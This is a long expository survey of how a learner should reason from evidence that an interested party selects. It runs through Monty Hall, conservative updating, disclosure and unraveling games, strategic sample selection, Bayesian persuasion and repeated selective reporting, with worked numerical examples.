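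De Cooman and Zaffalon say that a learner should strictly prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every remaining probability. The contestant therefore has no strict preference for switching, because switching and staying are equally good if the first door's probability is 1/2. They conclude that the contestant should remain undecided, although any payment for switching, however small, would make it strictly preferable. This advice is hard to accept, since switching is never worse than staying and may be much better.

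If the host may also decline to open a door, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's first door can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize. More generally, if every outcome that fits a report could also have led to some other report, the learner can use the prior only to rule out outcomes with zero probability. This condition holds when the sender can always stay silent.

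De Cooman and Zaffalon give a medical example. One patient in a hundred has a disease, and a perfect test detects it, but this patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves the probability of disease at 1 percent. But perhaps results go missing only when they are positive, or only when they are negative. Without knowing how results go missing, the doctor can't rule out any probability between 0 and 1. They advise finding out how the test produces missing values.

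The tenant who sees one favourable letter is in a similar position. Suppose the tenant knows that the landlord has ten letters, and assumes only that the landlord's choice depends on what the letters say. If the landlord shows a favourable letter only when all ten are favourable, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 in favour of a good flat. If the landlord does so only when exactly one is favourable, the ratio is about 9,800 in favour of a bad one. A tenant who starts with a probability of one half that the flat is good could therefore end up anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.999, depending on the rule. No sensible landlord would follow the second rule, but a learner who has not ruled out any selection rule has to allow for it.

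In many practical cases, the range is narrower. De Cooman and Zaffalon's conservative updating rule is for classifying a case when some facts about it are missing. It assumes that once you know the true facts, knowing which ones were missing tells you nothing more about the class. The learner fills in the missing facts in every possible way, computes the probability of each class for each completed record, and reports the lowest and highest probability for each class. If a patient's risk of an illness would be 2 percent as a non-smoker and 15 percent as a smoker, and the record doesn't say which, the risk is between 2 and 15 percent. The proportion of smokers in the population doesn't matter, because the patient may have had a reason not to answer.

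The rule is too cautious for a learner who knows that some facts went missing by chance. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) extends it to cases where chance hides some facts and an unknown process hides others. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer from seven yes-or-no facts, of which the doctor has only two. Under the earlier rule, the doctor has to consider all 32 ways of filling in the other five. If three of the five are missing by chance, the extended rule lets the doctor average over those three in the usual way and consider only the four combinations of the remaining two. If the doctor also knows that two of those combinations make no sense, only two are left.

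If a learner starts from the full range, learning more about the selection rule can only narrow it, whereas a learner who assumed one rule may have to abandon the answer completely. But Zaffalon and Miranda note that a learner usually can't tell from the data how facts went missing, even when the conclusion depends heavily on it.

### Why a plan made in advance can do better

The contestant's indecision in Monty Hall comes partly from updating all the probabilities after the door opens. A contestant who decides before the show to switch whatever happens will win two times in three, regardless of the host's rule, because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong.

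Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study this conflict for a learner who judges each action by its worst expected loss (the minimax criterion). In their simplest example, the learner must predict a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability 2/3, after seeing a signal that may be related to the fact in any way. The best plan in advance is to predict "yes" whatever the signal, which is wrong one time in three. If the learner instead waits for the signal and then conditions every probability distribution in the set, the fact's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever signal arrives. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. The minimax choice is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time, and the learner can foresee this before the signal arrives.

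Conditioning performs badly here because it leads the contestant to guard against combinations of probabilities that can't occur. In Monty Hall, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's first choice could be 1/2 after the host opens door 2, or 1/2 after the host opens door 3. It can't be 1/2 in both cases, because its average over the doors the host might open must equal the prior of 1/3. A contestant who updates after a door opens considers only that case, and so prepares for the worst host in each case separately.

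Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching to show the difference. Always switching is still the best plan in advance. A contestant who conditions the set and then applies the minimax criterion switches only about half the time, and so wins about half the time. A contestant who ignores the opened door stays to avoid the penalty, and wins a third of the time.

They explain the disagreement as a difference between two games. In the first, the adversary chooses a distribution from the set before the signal appears, and the learner should make a plan in advance and keep to it. In the second, the adversary chooses after seeing the signal, and the learner should condition on it. In this second game, the signal may help the adversary more than the learner, who can end up worse off for having seen it.

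The first game usually describes selected evidence better. The host chooses which door to open after the prize is in place, so the choice can't change how likely the prize was to be behind each door. Van Ommen and colleagues' method also belongs to this game. It evaluates an answer by its average performance over everything the sender might say, so it can recommend switching when the conservative method can't.

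### Bounds when the learner knows how much is hidden

Sometimes the learner knows what share of the data is hidden. Economists often use bounds associated with Charles Manski, which in the simplest case require only arithmetic. Suppose that a learner wants the average of some outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, sees 80 percent of the outcomes, and finds that they average 0.7. The hidden outcomes could all be 0 or all be 1:

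lowest possible mean = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

highest possible mean = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

These bounds hold however the sender chose what to hide. Their width is the hidden share multiplied by the length of the scale, here 0.2. Doubling the number of outcomes does not narrow the bounds if the sender still hides a fifth of them. If a decision depends on whether the mean is above 0.5, the learner can already make it. If the threshold is 0.6, the learner needs to see more of the data or know more about the sender. A learner who is confident that the hidden outcomes are no better on average than the visible ones can lower the upper bound to 0.7.

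In the LessWrong coin problem, the sender hides 95 percent of the tosses, so the share of heads in the full set could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.985. The learner can't tell from this range whether the coin favours heads or tails.

### Discounting for the sender's freedom to choose

The LessWrong conjecture is that the learner can subtract the sample's description length from its face value as evidence. This leaves a constant unspecified, but the main numbers are easy to work out. The sample has 40 more heads than tails, so at face value it multiplies the odds on the heads-leaning coin by 2⁴⁰, which is 40 bits of evidence.

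There are about 2⁵⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 tosses out of 2,000, so it takes about 568 bits to specify which ones the sender picked. This is far more than the 40 bits of evidence, so no evidence is left after subtracting it. If the sender picked 100 consecutive tosses, there are only 1,901 possible blocks, and specifying one takes about 11 bits. Subtracting 11 from 40 leaves 29 bits, or odds of more than 500 million to 1.

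The reason for the subtraction is an inequality called the union bound. Suppose that the coin really favours tails, and fix a set of 100 positions before anyone tosses it. The likelihood ratio in favour of the heads-leaning coin, computed from those positions, averages exactly 1 over all the ways the tosses could come out. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach t with probability at most 1/t. If the sender can choose among N sets of positions, the chance that at least one of them reaches t is at most the sum of the separate chances:

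P(some available set has a likelihood ratio of at least t | the coin favours tails) ≤ N / t

For consecutive blocks, N is 1,901 and t is 2⁴⁰, so a sender restricted to such blocks has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of finding one this misleading. If the sender can choose any 100 tosses, the formula gives a bound of 2⁵²⁸, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Such a sender is practically certain to succeed, since a tails-leaning coin produces about 667 heads in 2,000 tosses.

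The learner can subtract a different number of bits for each selection, based on its description length. Each set of positions gets a binary code, and no code forms the beginning of another. If ℓ is the length of a set's code, the values of 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1. By the same argument, after the learner subtracts ℓ, the chance that at least one selection still has k or more bits in favour of the wrong coin is at most 2^(−k). A learner who changes their mind only when at least 20 bits remain will be misled in fewer than one in a million cases, even by an adversary who sees every toss and knows the code.

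This supports part of the conjecture, but only under two restrictions. First, the code must describe positions without mentioning results. Otherwise, a sender could use a very short description such as "the first 70 heads and the first 30 tails" and nearly always find a sample that fits it, whichever coin they tossed. Second, the learner must choose the code before seeing the selection, or at least not fit it to the selection, because almost any set of positions has a short name in some language.

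The total number of tosses also matters. With two million tosses there are about 2²¹ blocks, leaving 19 bits. If the learner has no idea how long the sender kept tossing, it isn't clear how much to subtract.

Even with those restrictions, the bound doesn't give the learner a posterior. It limits the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an adversary can produce such strong evidence when the coin favours tails, but not the numerator, which is the chance that the sender would show such a block when the coin favours heads. Suppose a sender knows which way the coin is biased and shows a heads-heavy block only when it favours tails. The sender will rarely find such a block, but showing one proves that the coin favours tails, while the conjecture would have the learner become confident that it favours heads.

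The learner can fill this gap with a fairly weak assumption. Suppose that, if the coin favoured heads, the sender would have at least a one in a thousand chance of showing a block with 40 or more bits of evidence for that bias. The likelihood ratio for seeing such a block is then at least 0.001 × 2⁴⁰ / 1,901, or about 580,000. No such assumption helps much when the sender can pick any 100 tosses. Either coin would almost certainly supply 70 heads and 30 tails to pick from, so the mix the learner sees mostly reflects what the sender wanted to show.

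### Ignoring selected evidence

Courts keep whole classes of evidence from juries, and some investors follow similar rules. The argument for such rules is that if you noticed a fact only because someone hoped it would mislead you, updating on it will probably make your beliefs less accurate. Ignoring the fact makes its expected value zero, which is an improvement if the value was negative. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its admirers could truthfully say that it had repeatedly been named the most innovative company in the United States. But an investor couldn't learn from this who had awarded the title, or whether innovative companies make good investments.

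In practice, courts and investors accept some evidence from interested parties, if it is hard to manipulate or comes from someone who would suffer for misleading them. An investor may read a company's accounts because accounting rules limit how the company can present the figures, and its press releases because shareholders can sue over false claims. This resembles the safe procedure from the previous section, where the sender picks a question without regard to the facts. A learner who decides in advance which kinds of evidence to accept leaves the sender less room to choose.

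A Bayesian who knows the selection rule doesn't expect to lose accuracy by looking at evidence, so ignoring it makes sense only for a learner who might get the rule wrong. For the speaker who names three random heads whenever possible, we can measure each learner's error as the squared difference between their probability for the heads-biased coin and the truth, which is 1 or 0. A learner who ignores the speaker stays at a half and has an expected error of 0.25. That is better than the 0.32 of a naive learner, who believes the speaker and disregards silence, but worse than the 0.21 of a learner who knows the rule.

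Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring information can be optimal under the minimax criterion. This is the case if, for every probability the learner considers possible for the fact in question, the signal could be unrelated to the fact as far as the learner knows. A sender who freely chooses which 100 tosses to show comes very close to meeting this condition, since the sender could show 70 heads and 30 tails with either coin.

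The die example doesn't meet that condition. A true report of {1, 2, 3, 4} rules out 5 and 6, whatever the sender's motive. A learner who ignored the report and kept giving every number a probability of 1/6 would lose 2.58 bits per roll instead of the 1.92 that the worst-case answer guarantees.

An adversary can also exploit a learner who ignores evidence. If the learner disregards any fact that comes from an interested party, the adversary may be able to bury a damaging fact by getting a known partisan to announce it first. The learner can avoid this by ignoring only the partisan's announcement and still accepting the fact from anyone who would have reported it either way.

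## When an interested party picks the facts

A learner who knows what the sender wants does not need to prepare for every possible selection rule. In disclosure games, where the sender can stay silent but not lie, the learner infers the rule from the sender's motive. The usual solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy and the learner is right about the sender's strategy.

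### Silence as an admission

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can write any true statement on the label or leave it blank. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can infer from a blank label that the box is empty. Once buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

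Economists call this argument unraveling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each can show an employer a transcript or withhold it, and the employer values any student who withholds at the average grade of all who do. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more show their transcripts. The others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would gain by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 show theirs too. The average falls to 2.225, and the process continues until it reaches 2.0 and nobody can gain by withholding.

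In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result for a salesman who has many facts about a product and can describe them as precisely or as vaguely as he likes. The salesman can always reveal everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as the full facts would. But the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so the estimates must be right on average, by the same law that keeps a learner's average belief at the prior. Since the estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either, and the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had revealed everything.

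In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one.

If the landlord is free to show all ten letters but shows only one favourable letter, a tenant who knows this can infer by unraveling that the landlord has only one. That is evidence of about 9,800 to 1 against the flat. For a tenant who knew nothing about the landlord's motives, that figure was the far end of the range of possible values.

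But the tenant has to know that there are ten letters. Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and that disclosing and checking the number cost nothing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests making the number of facts random and impossible to verify, but doesn't pursue the idea.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

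In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its earnings. His explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose that some of the students have no transcript and can't prove it. Let p be the share without one, μ the average grade of all students, and F(T) the share of grades below T. A student with a transcript shows it if the grade is higher than the employer's estimate for quiet students, so that estimate is also the cutoff, T:

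T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × (average grade below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

The first term in the numerator represents students without transcripts, and the second represents students who are hiding a low grade. If one student in ten has no transcript, T is about 2.48, and the lowest-graded 24 percent of students with transcripts don't show them. If half have none, T rises to 2.83. Even if only one student in a hundred lacks a transcript, everyone with a grade below 2.18 can hide it.

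The employer's estimates are right on average. When one student in ten has no transcript, about two thirds of the students who don't show one are hiding a grade, and they average 2.24. The rest, who have no transcript, average 3.0. The employer can't tell the two groups apart and values both at 2.48, so the students without transcripts lose out because others hide theirs.

Smith also notes a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest average that quiet students could have under any disclosure policy. An employer who knows p but not the students' strategy can therefore reach the same estimate by assuming the worst case, the strategy that makes this average lowest.

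The employer does need to know p. If the employer thinks half the students lack transcripts when only a tenth do, it values quiet students at 2.83. Every student with a lower grade then keeps quiet, and the quiet students actually average 2.54.

Senders may also stay silent because disclosure has a cost. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, a sender discloses only if the gain from disclosing exceeds a cost c. With these grades, the cutoff for disclosure is 2 + 2c, so if c is a tenth of a grade point, everyone with a grade below 2.2 stays silent.

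Later papers change what the sender wants or what else the learner can see. Gao and Lu (2024, *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*) consider an investor who may find evidence about a firm, takes a position in its shares and then decides what to publish. In their model, the investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether the investor has any. An investor who can bet on a fall in the share price as well as a rise has less reason to hide bad news.

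Outside news can also change what a manager discloses. Jung and Kwon (1988) observe in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that managers may reveal mildly bad news after investors learn something bad elsewhere, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. The disclosure also shows investors that the manager had chosen to withhold the news earlier.

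But outside news that may be fake can reduce disclosure. In the basic model of *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), news can be real only if the manager is informed. If good news appears and the manager doesn't confirm it, investors suspect that it is fake and think it more likely that the manager had nothing to disclose. That makes silence safer, so managers withhold more than in Dye's model. Investors may still learn more overall, because some of the news is real.

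Managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites a study which found that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit, whereas these models usually assume that they care only about today's share price. A learner who is wrong about the sender's aims will misread silence, and may conclude that a sender with nothing to hide is hiding the worst.

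### Showing the best of several draws

Sometimes the sender must show a fixed number of items. Candidates for teaching posts in France draw two subjects at random and choose which one to present. An examiner learns less from seeing the better of two performances than from seeing both. Does the examiner learn more or less from the better performance than from one picked at random?

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies a sender who privately sees k random draws and shows n of them to a learner. In the simplest version, n is 1, and each draw is the true state plus noise, such as a candidate's ability plus luck. The learner knows k and the distribution of the noise. A sender who always wants the learner to choose a higher action, such as a higher grade, will show the n highest draws, and a learner who expects this can allow for it.

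Selection raises the observation and changes its spread. A learner who knows k can subtract the average increase, so the remaining effect depends on whether the selected draws vary more or less than random ones.

For example, suppose strong candidates are one unit better than weak ones, and the examiner sets the pass mark so that 20 percent of weak candidates pass. The table compares one random answer with the best of ten, for three kinds of noise. The spread is the standard deviation.

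| Noise | Spread, one random answer | Spread, best of ten | Strong candidates who fail, one random answer | Strong candidates who fail, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.59 | 44% | 18% |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.24 | 46% | 54% |
| Gumbel | 1.28 | 1.28 | 55% | 55% |

With normal noise, very high draws are so rare that the best of ten usually falls within a narrow range. With exponential noise, which has a sharp lower limit and a long upper tail, low draws are the most revealing because a strong candidate can never score below a certain level. Selecting the best draw removes these low draws. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values, is exactly between these two cases.

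The general condition comes from the formula for the highest draw. Let F(ε) be the probability that one draw of noise falls below ε. The highest of k draws falls below ε only if all of them do, which has probability F(ε)ᵏ. Taking logarithms twice turns the power into a sum:

log(−log F(ε)ᵏ) = log k + log(−log F(ε))

Selection therefore raises the curve log(−log F) by log k without changing its shape. For Gumbel noise, F(ε) = exp(−e^(−ε)) and the curve is a straight line with slope −1. Raising this line by log k is the same as moving it to the right by log k, so selection adds a constant to the noise, which the learner can subtract.

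For normal noise, the curve gets steeper towards the right. Raising it moves each percentile of the noise out to a steeper part, where the percentiles are closer together, so the spread shrinks. For exponential noise, the curve gets flatter and the percentiles move apart.

Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selecting from more draws always helps the learner if −log F is log-concave, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. This means that the curve log(−log F) never bends upwards. If the curve never bends downwards, selecting from more draws always hurts the learner. Both results hold for a wide class of decisions in which a better state calls for a higher action. For senders who show several items, they use a somewhat stronger condition on f/F, where f is the density of the noise.

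With exponential noise, selecting the highest draw hurts the learner, but selecting the lowest helps. No kind of noise makes both hurt. If someone takes two draws and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, without saying which, the learner has in effect seen one random draw. Telling the learner which it was can't make them worse off, so at least one kind of selection must be harmless. Therefore, when the noise is symmetric, neither kind can be harmful for every decision.

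As the number of draws, k, grows, the learner approaches full information if and only if the hazard rate of the noise, f/(1 − F), has no upper limit. This rate measures how quickly the remaining probability shrinks in the upper tail. It keeps rising for normal noise, so the highest of enough draws reveals the state almost exactly. With exponential noise, the spread of the highest draw levels off at 1.28 because the hazard rate is constant.

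Convergence can be very slow. With normal noise, the best of 100 draws still has a spread of 0.43, about the same as the average of five random draws, while the average of all 100 would have a spread of 0.1. Selected data can be more informative than the same amount of random data, but it is still much less informative than the full set.

The limit also depends on the far tail of the noise distribution, which is hard to check. Di Tillio and colleagues note that distributions arbitrarily close to one with an exponential tail can lead to full information instead. Two learners could fit almost the same noise distribution to past data and still disagree about how much they can learn from the best of a million draws.

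The learner must also know or correctly anticipate k. With normal noise, a learner who mistakes the best of ten for a random draw will overestimate the state by 1.54 on average. One who expects selection but thinks k is 10 when it is 100 will be off by 0.97. Gumbel noise is neutral only for a learner who subtracts the right constant. A naive learner will be off by log k, or 2.3 when k is 10.

Di Tillio and colleagues also let the sender secretly choose k, the number of draws, at a cost. In equilibrium, the learner works out how many draws the sender would take given those costs, so secrecy doesn't help the sender. This result requires the learner to know the costs.

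A sender who can show any number of draws again faces unraveling and ends up showing all of them. But the learner does better by agreeing to look at only one draw if each takes effort to read, the sender can obtain draws easily enough, and the noise has an unbounded hazard rate. The sender then collects many draws to find a good one, so the learner gets a very informative observation while reading only one item.

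### Anecdotes

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies a sender who cares about the truth but disagrees with the learner about what to do, unlike an exam candidate, who wants the highest possible grade whatever their ability. For example, a politician and a voter may both want more mask-wearing if a disease is more dangerous, but the politician always wants somewhat more than the voter does. The politician has n true anecdotes, each equal to the real danger plus random noise, and passes on one.

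The voter corrects for the exaggeration they expect. If they expect anecdotes to overstate the danger by 1 on average, they subtract 1. But the politician then wants to overstate it by a little more than 1, to move the voter towards the politician's own preference. The voter anticipates this and subtracts more, which gives the politician a reason to exaggerate more.

It stops growing because the politician runs out of suitable anecdotes. The politician aims for a certain exaggeration and sends the anecdote closest to it. Extreme anecdotes are rare, so the closest one tends to fall short. In equilibrium, the average shortfall equals the difference in preferences:

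intended exaggeration − average exaggeration = politician's ideal action − voter's ideal action

With many anecdotes, one will fall almost exactly on any moderate target. Even a small disagreement therefore pushes the target far out, to where anecdotes are scarce enough that the closest one falls short of it by the required amount.

The politician's effort doesn't shift the voter's average belief, because the voter subtracts the right amount, but it makes the message less precise. Although an anecdote close to the truth was almost certainly available, the voter gets an extreme one, whose distance from the truth varies much more. The politician loses too, because they also want the voter to respond to the real danger.

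As a result, a learner may prefer a like-minded sender with few anecdotes to an expert with many, if the expert's preferences are different enough from the learner's. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with Laplace noise, which looks like two exponential distributions back to back. If a single anecdote has a variance of 2, the most extreme of a huge number has a variance of about 1.64, and further anecdotes don't reduce it. A like-minded sender with only two anecdotes can send the one closer to the truth, which has a variance of 0.5.

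The comparison favours the friend by assuming that they know the truth and lack only a good anecdote to convey it. The result also depends on the noise. With normal noise, the variance of the most extreme anecdote falls towards zero as the number of anecdotes grows, so an expert with enough anecdotes is always better than the friend, however much the expert disagrees with the learner. If a single anecdote has a variance of 1, the friend's choice from two has a variance of 0.36, and the most extreme of an expert's ten has a variance of 0.34.

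Both sides would gain if the sender could commit to a rule in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues show that such a sender would choose the rule that gives the learner the most precise information, however much the two disagree. With many anecdotes and well-behaved noise, this means sending the anecdote closest to the sender's own best estimate. A newspaper with a reputation to protect may be able to make such a commitment. Without commitment, voters can correct for the exaggeration only if they know the size of the disagreement, the number of anecdotes and the distribution of the noise. A voter who wrongly thinks the politician shares their preferences will believe the exaggeration.

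### The most a sender can achieve

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow ask how far a sender with complete freedom to design the evidence could influence a rational learner. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge values the two kinds of correct verdict equally, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least a half. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows the method and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

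With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30 percent of cases. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones:

P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that half of those convicted are innocent.

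No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty must average out to the prior of 0.3, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the conviction rate can be at most 0.3 / 0.5. The prosecutor reaches this limit with an investigation that leaves the judge's belief at exactly 0.5 when the judge convicts and at 0 when the judge acquits.

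Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posterior beliefs, with a probability for each, Bayes-plausible if it averages to the prior. A rational learner's posterior beliefs must be Bayes-plausible. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that for every such set, there is an investigation that produces it. The sender can therefore choose the best Bayes-plausible set without considering the details of possible investigations.

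This is an upper limit for disclosure games too, since the learner's beliefs must average to the prior in any equilibrium. If a prosecutor were known to hold conclusive evidence about every defendant, unraveling would limit convictions to 30 percent of cases. The convictions in the other 30 percent come from the prosecutor's ability to choose in advance what the investigation will leave uncertain.

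The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Acquitting everyone gives the wrong verdict for the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty, and following the investigation does so for the 30 percent who are innocent but convicted. A rational learner who knows exactly how the sender produced the evidence may still be no better off for having seen it.

Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcomes are the same without the seemingly unrealistic requirement that the prosecutor report an unhelpful result, if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides how much of it to reveal in verifiable form. The judge knows what the prosecutor has looked into, and so takes silence as a sign that the result was unhelpful.

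The limit doesn't protect a judge who is mistaken about the investigation. If the judge thinks incriminating results are always reliable, the prosecutor can win every case by designing an investigation that incriminates everyone.

### When the two sides misjudge each other

Most of these models assume common knowledge of the prior probabilities, the sender's aims and the evidence the sender might have. This means that both sides know these things, know that the other side knows them, and so on.

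The sender depends on these assumptions too. Robertson extends the prosecutor example to a loss-averse judge, who counts convicting an innocent person as a loss and not just as a missed gain. Robertson shows that one of the results depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is. If convicting an innocent defendant is twice as bad for the judge as a correct verdict is good, the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 3/4, and the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.75 = 40 percent of cases. If the prosecutor doesn't know this and runs the original investigation, the judge's belief in guilt never rises above a half and nobody is convicted.

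*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. In the original example, a prosecutor who thinks that 60 percent of defendants are guilty would expect the same investigation to produce convictions in 77 percent of cases. If the prosecutor is right about the defendants, the judge will convict that often, because the 60 percent limit on convictions holds only if the judge's prior is correct.

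In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) keep the shared prior and assume that everyone is rational, but don't assume that each side correctly predicts what the other will do. In their example, a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. has a security video showing them in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video's existence suggests innocence, because it would have been hard to reach the shop in time. Bull and Watson call this the face-value signal. The defendant's decision to show the video is a separate signal about what the defendant privately knows. A careful criminal might have gone to the stadium just to appear on camera, so a jury that thinks mainly such people would show the video could take it as a sign of guilt.

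Suppose that half of defendants are guilty, that each knows whether they did it, and that the video exists for 60 percent of the innocent and 20 percent of the guilty. Taken at face value, the video triples the odds of innocence. But innocent defendants may withhold it because they fear the jury will think the alibi is staged, while guilty defendants may show it because they expect the jury to be impressed. The jury may believe that only innocent defendants show such videos. A rational person could hold any of these beliefs about other rational people, yet together they make the jury certain of a defendant's innocence only when the defendant is guilty.

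The jury's expected squared error is 0.21 if it sees every video that exists, 0.25 if the court excludes videos, and 0.39 in the mix-up. The possible harm from admitting the video is therefore more than three times the possible benefit. Bull and Watson prove that whenever such a mix-up is possible, the worst-case harm exceeds the benefit of the face-value signal.

An equilibrium analysis would miss the danger, because it assumes that the jury knows which defendants show their videos. If there is any chance that a video will come out anyway, for example because a judge orders it, the only equilibrium in this example is for every defendant who has a video to show it. But many defendants and jurors have never been to court and have no shared experience from which to learn what the others will do.

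The problem disappears if the evidence is strong enough compared with what the defendant privately knows. Suppose the defendant's private information could change the odds of innocence by a factor of at most two. Even if the jury assumes that only the most incriminated defendants show the video, the odds of innocence still rise by a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5. Every defendant can work this out, so everyone who has a video shows it, and the jury can take it at face value.

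Bull and Watson conclude that a court worried about the worst case should exclude evidence when what the jury infers from a party's choice to disclose it could outweigh the evidence itself. They see this as justifying the American rule that lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Their analysis doesn't estimate how often juries and defendants misjudge each other, and a court that expects such misjudgments to be rare might reasonably admit the video.

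## Whether more data defeats a selective reporter

In most disclosure games, the sender reports once. A learner who can keep asking for evidence might do better, since the average of a large random sample is usually close to the true average. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2026) study whether repeated evidence still reveals the truth when a sender chooses every item the learner sees. In their model, the sender never stops reporting and every report is true. Whether the learner must eventually find out the truth depends on how much choice the sender has each time, and a small increase in that choice can block learning completely.

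### One signal out of two

In the main model, a firm is either good or bad. In each period, the sender privately sees two independent signals about the firm, each favourable or unfavourable, and must show the learner exactly one. The sender can't invent a signal.

Let θ be the probability that a signal is favourable, which is higher for a good firm. A sender who shows an unfavourable signal whenever possible makes a favourable report only when both signals are favourable, which has probability θ². A sender with the opposite policy makes a favourable report unless both signals are unfavourable. By mixing the two policies, the sender can produce any frequency between these limits:

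θ² ≤ frequency of favourable reports ≤ 1 − (1 − θ)²

The result depends on whether the range for a good firm overlaps the range for a bad one. In the symmetric version of the model, every signal matches the truth with the same probability, called its accuracy.

| Accuracy of each signal | Favourable reports, good firm | Favourable reports, bad firm | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.36 | None |
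| 3/5 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.64 |

When signals have an accuracy of 4/5, a sender trying as hard as possible to make a good firm look bad will still show favourable signals 64 percent of the time, and no sender can show favourable signals about a bad firm more than 36 percent of the time. Given enough reports, the learner can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether more than half are favourable, without knowing the selection rule or what the sender wants. Selection does slow the learner down. Against the most obstructive sender, it takes nearly 70 reports to bring the chance of error below 1 percent, compared with 13 if the sender picked a signal at random each time.

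When each signal has an accuracy of 3/5, a sender who knows the truth and shows one signal from each pair can make exactly half of the reports favourable for either kind of firm. A good firm produces two favourable signals 36 percent of the time and a mixed pair 48 percent of the time, so the sender shows the favourable signal from about 29 percent of the mixed pairs. For a bad firm, the sender shows the favourable signal from about 71 percent of the mixed pairs. Every report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the learner gains no information about the firm, even from a million reports.

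The boundary is where the lowest frequency for a good firm equals the highest for a bad one. For signals of accuracy φ, these frequencies are φ² and 1 − φ², which are equal when φ = 1/√2, or about 0.707. By the same reasoning, if the sender sees k signals and shows one, the ranges stay apart only if φᵏ is above 1/2. With an accuracy of 4/5, they stay apart if the sender chooses from three signals but overlap if it chooses from four.

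The coin from LessWrong favours one side by two to one, so its accuracy is 2/3. That is low enough that a sender who knew its bias and showed one toss from every pair could keep the learner at the prior forever. The sender in the original post showed only one toss in 20, and the accuracy would have to be above 0.966 to prevent this with that much choice. The learner should ask for more accurate evidence or give the sender less choice, because more reports of the same kind may not help.

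### When the sender is learning too

A sender who doesn't know the truth can't coordinate its choices with the truth as easily as one who does. Bird and Frug illustrate this with a politician and a bureaucrat. The politician will enact one of two reforms once confident enough about which is right, but the bureaucrat wants neither. Both start with no idea which reform is right. In each period, the bureaucrat sees two signals and must pass on one.

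The politician always learns something from the first report. When the two signals conflict, the bureaucrat can't tell which reform is right, so the choice of which signal to show can't depend on the truth. When they agree, the bureaucrat has to show a signal for the reform they both favour. A signal in favour of a reform is therefore more likely to reach the politician if that reform is the right one.

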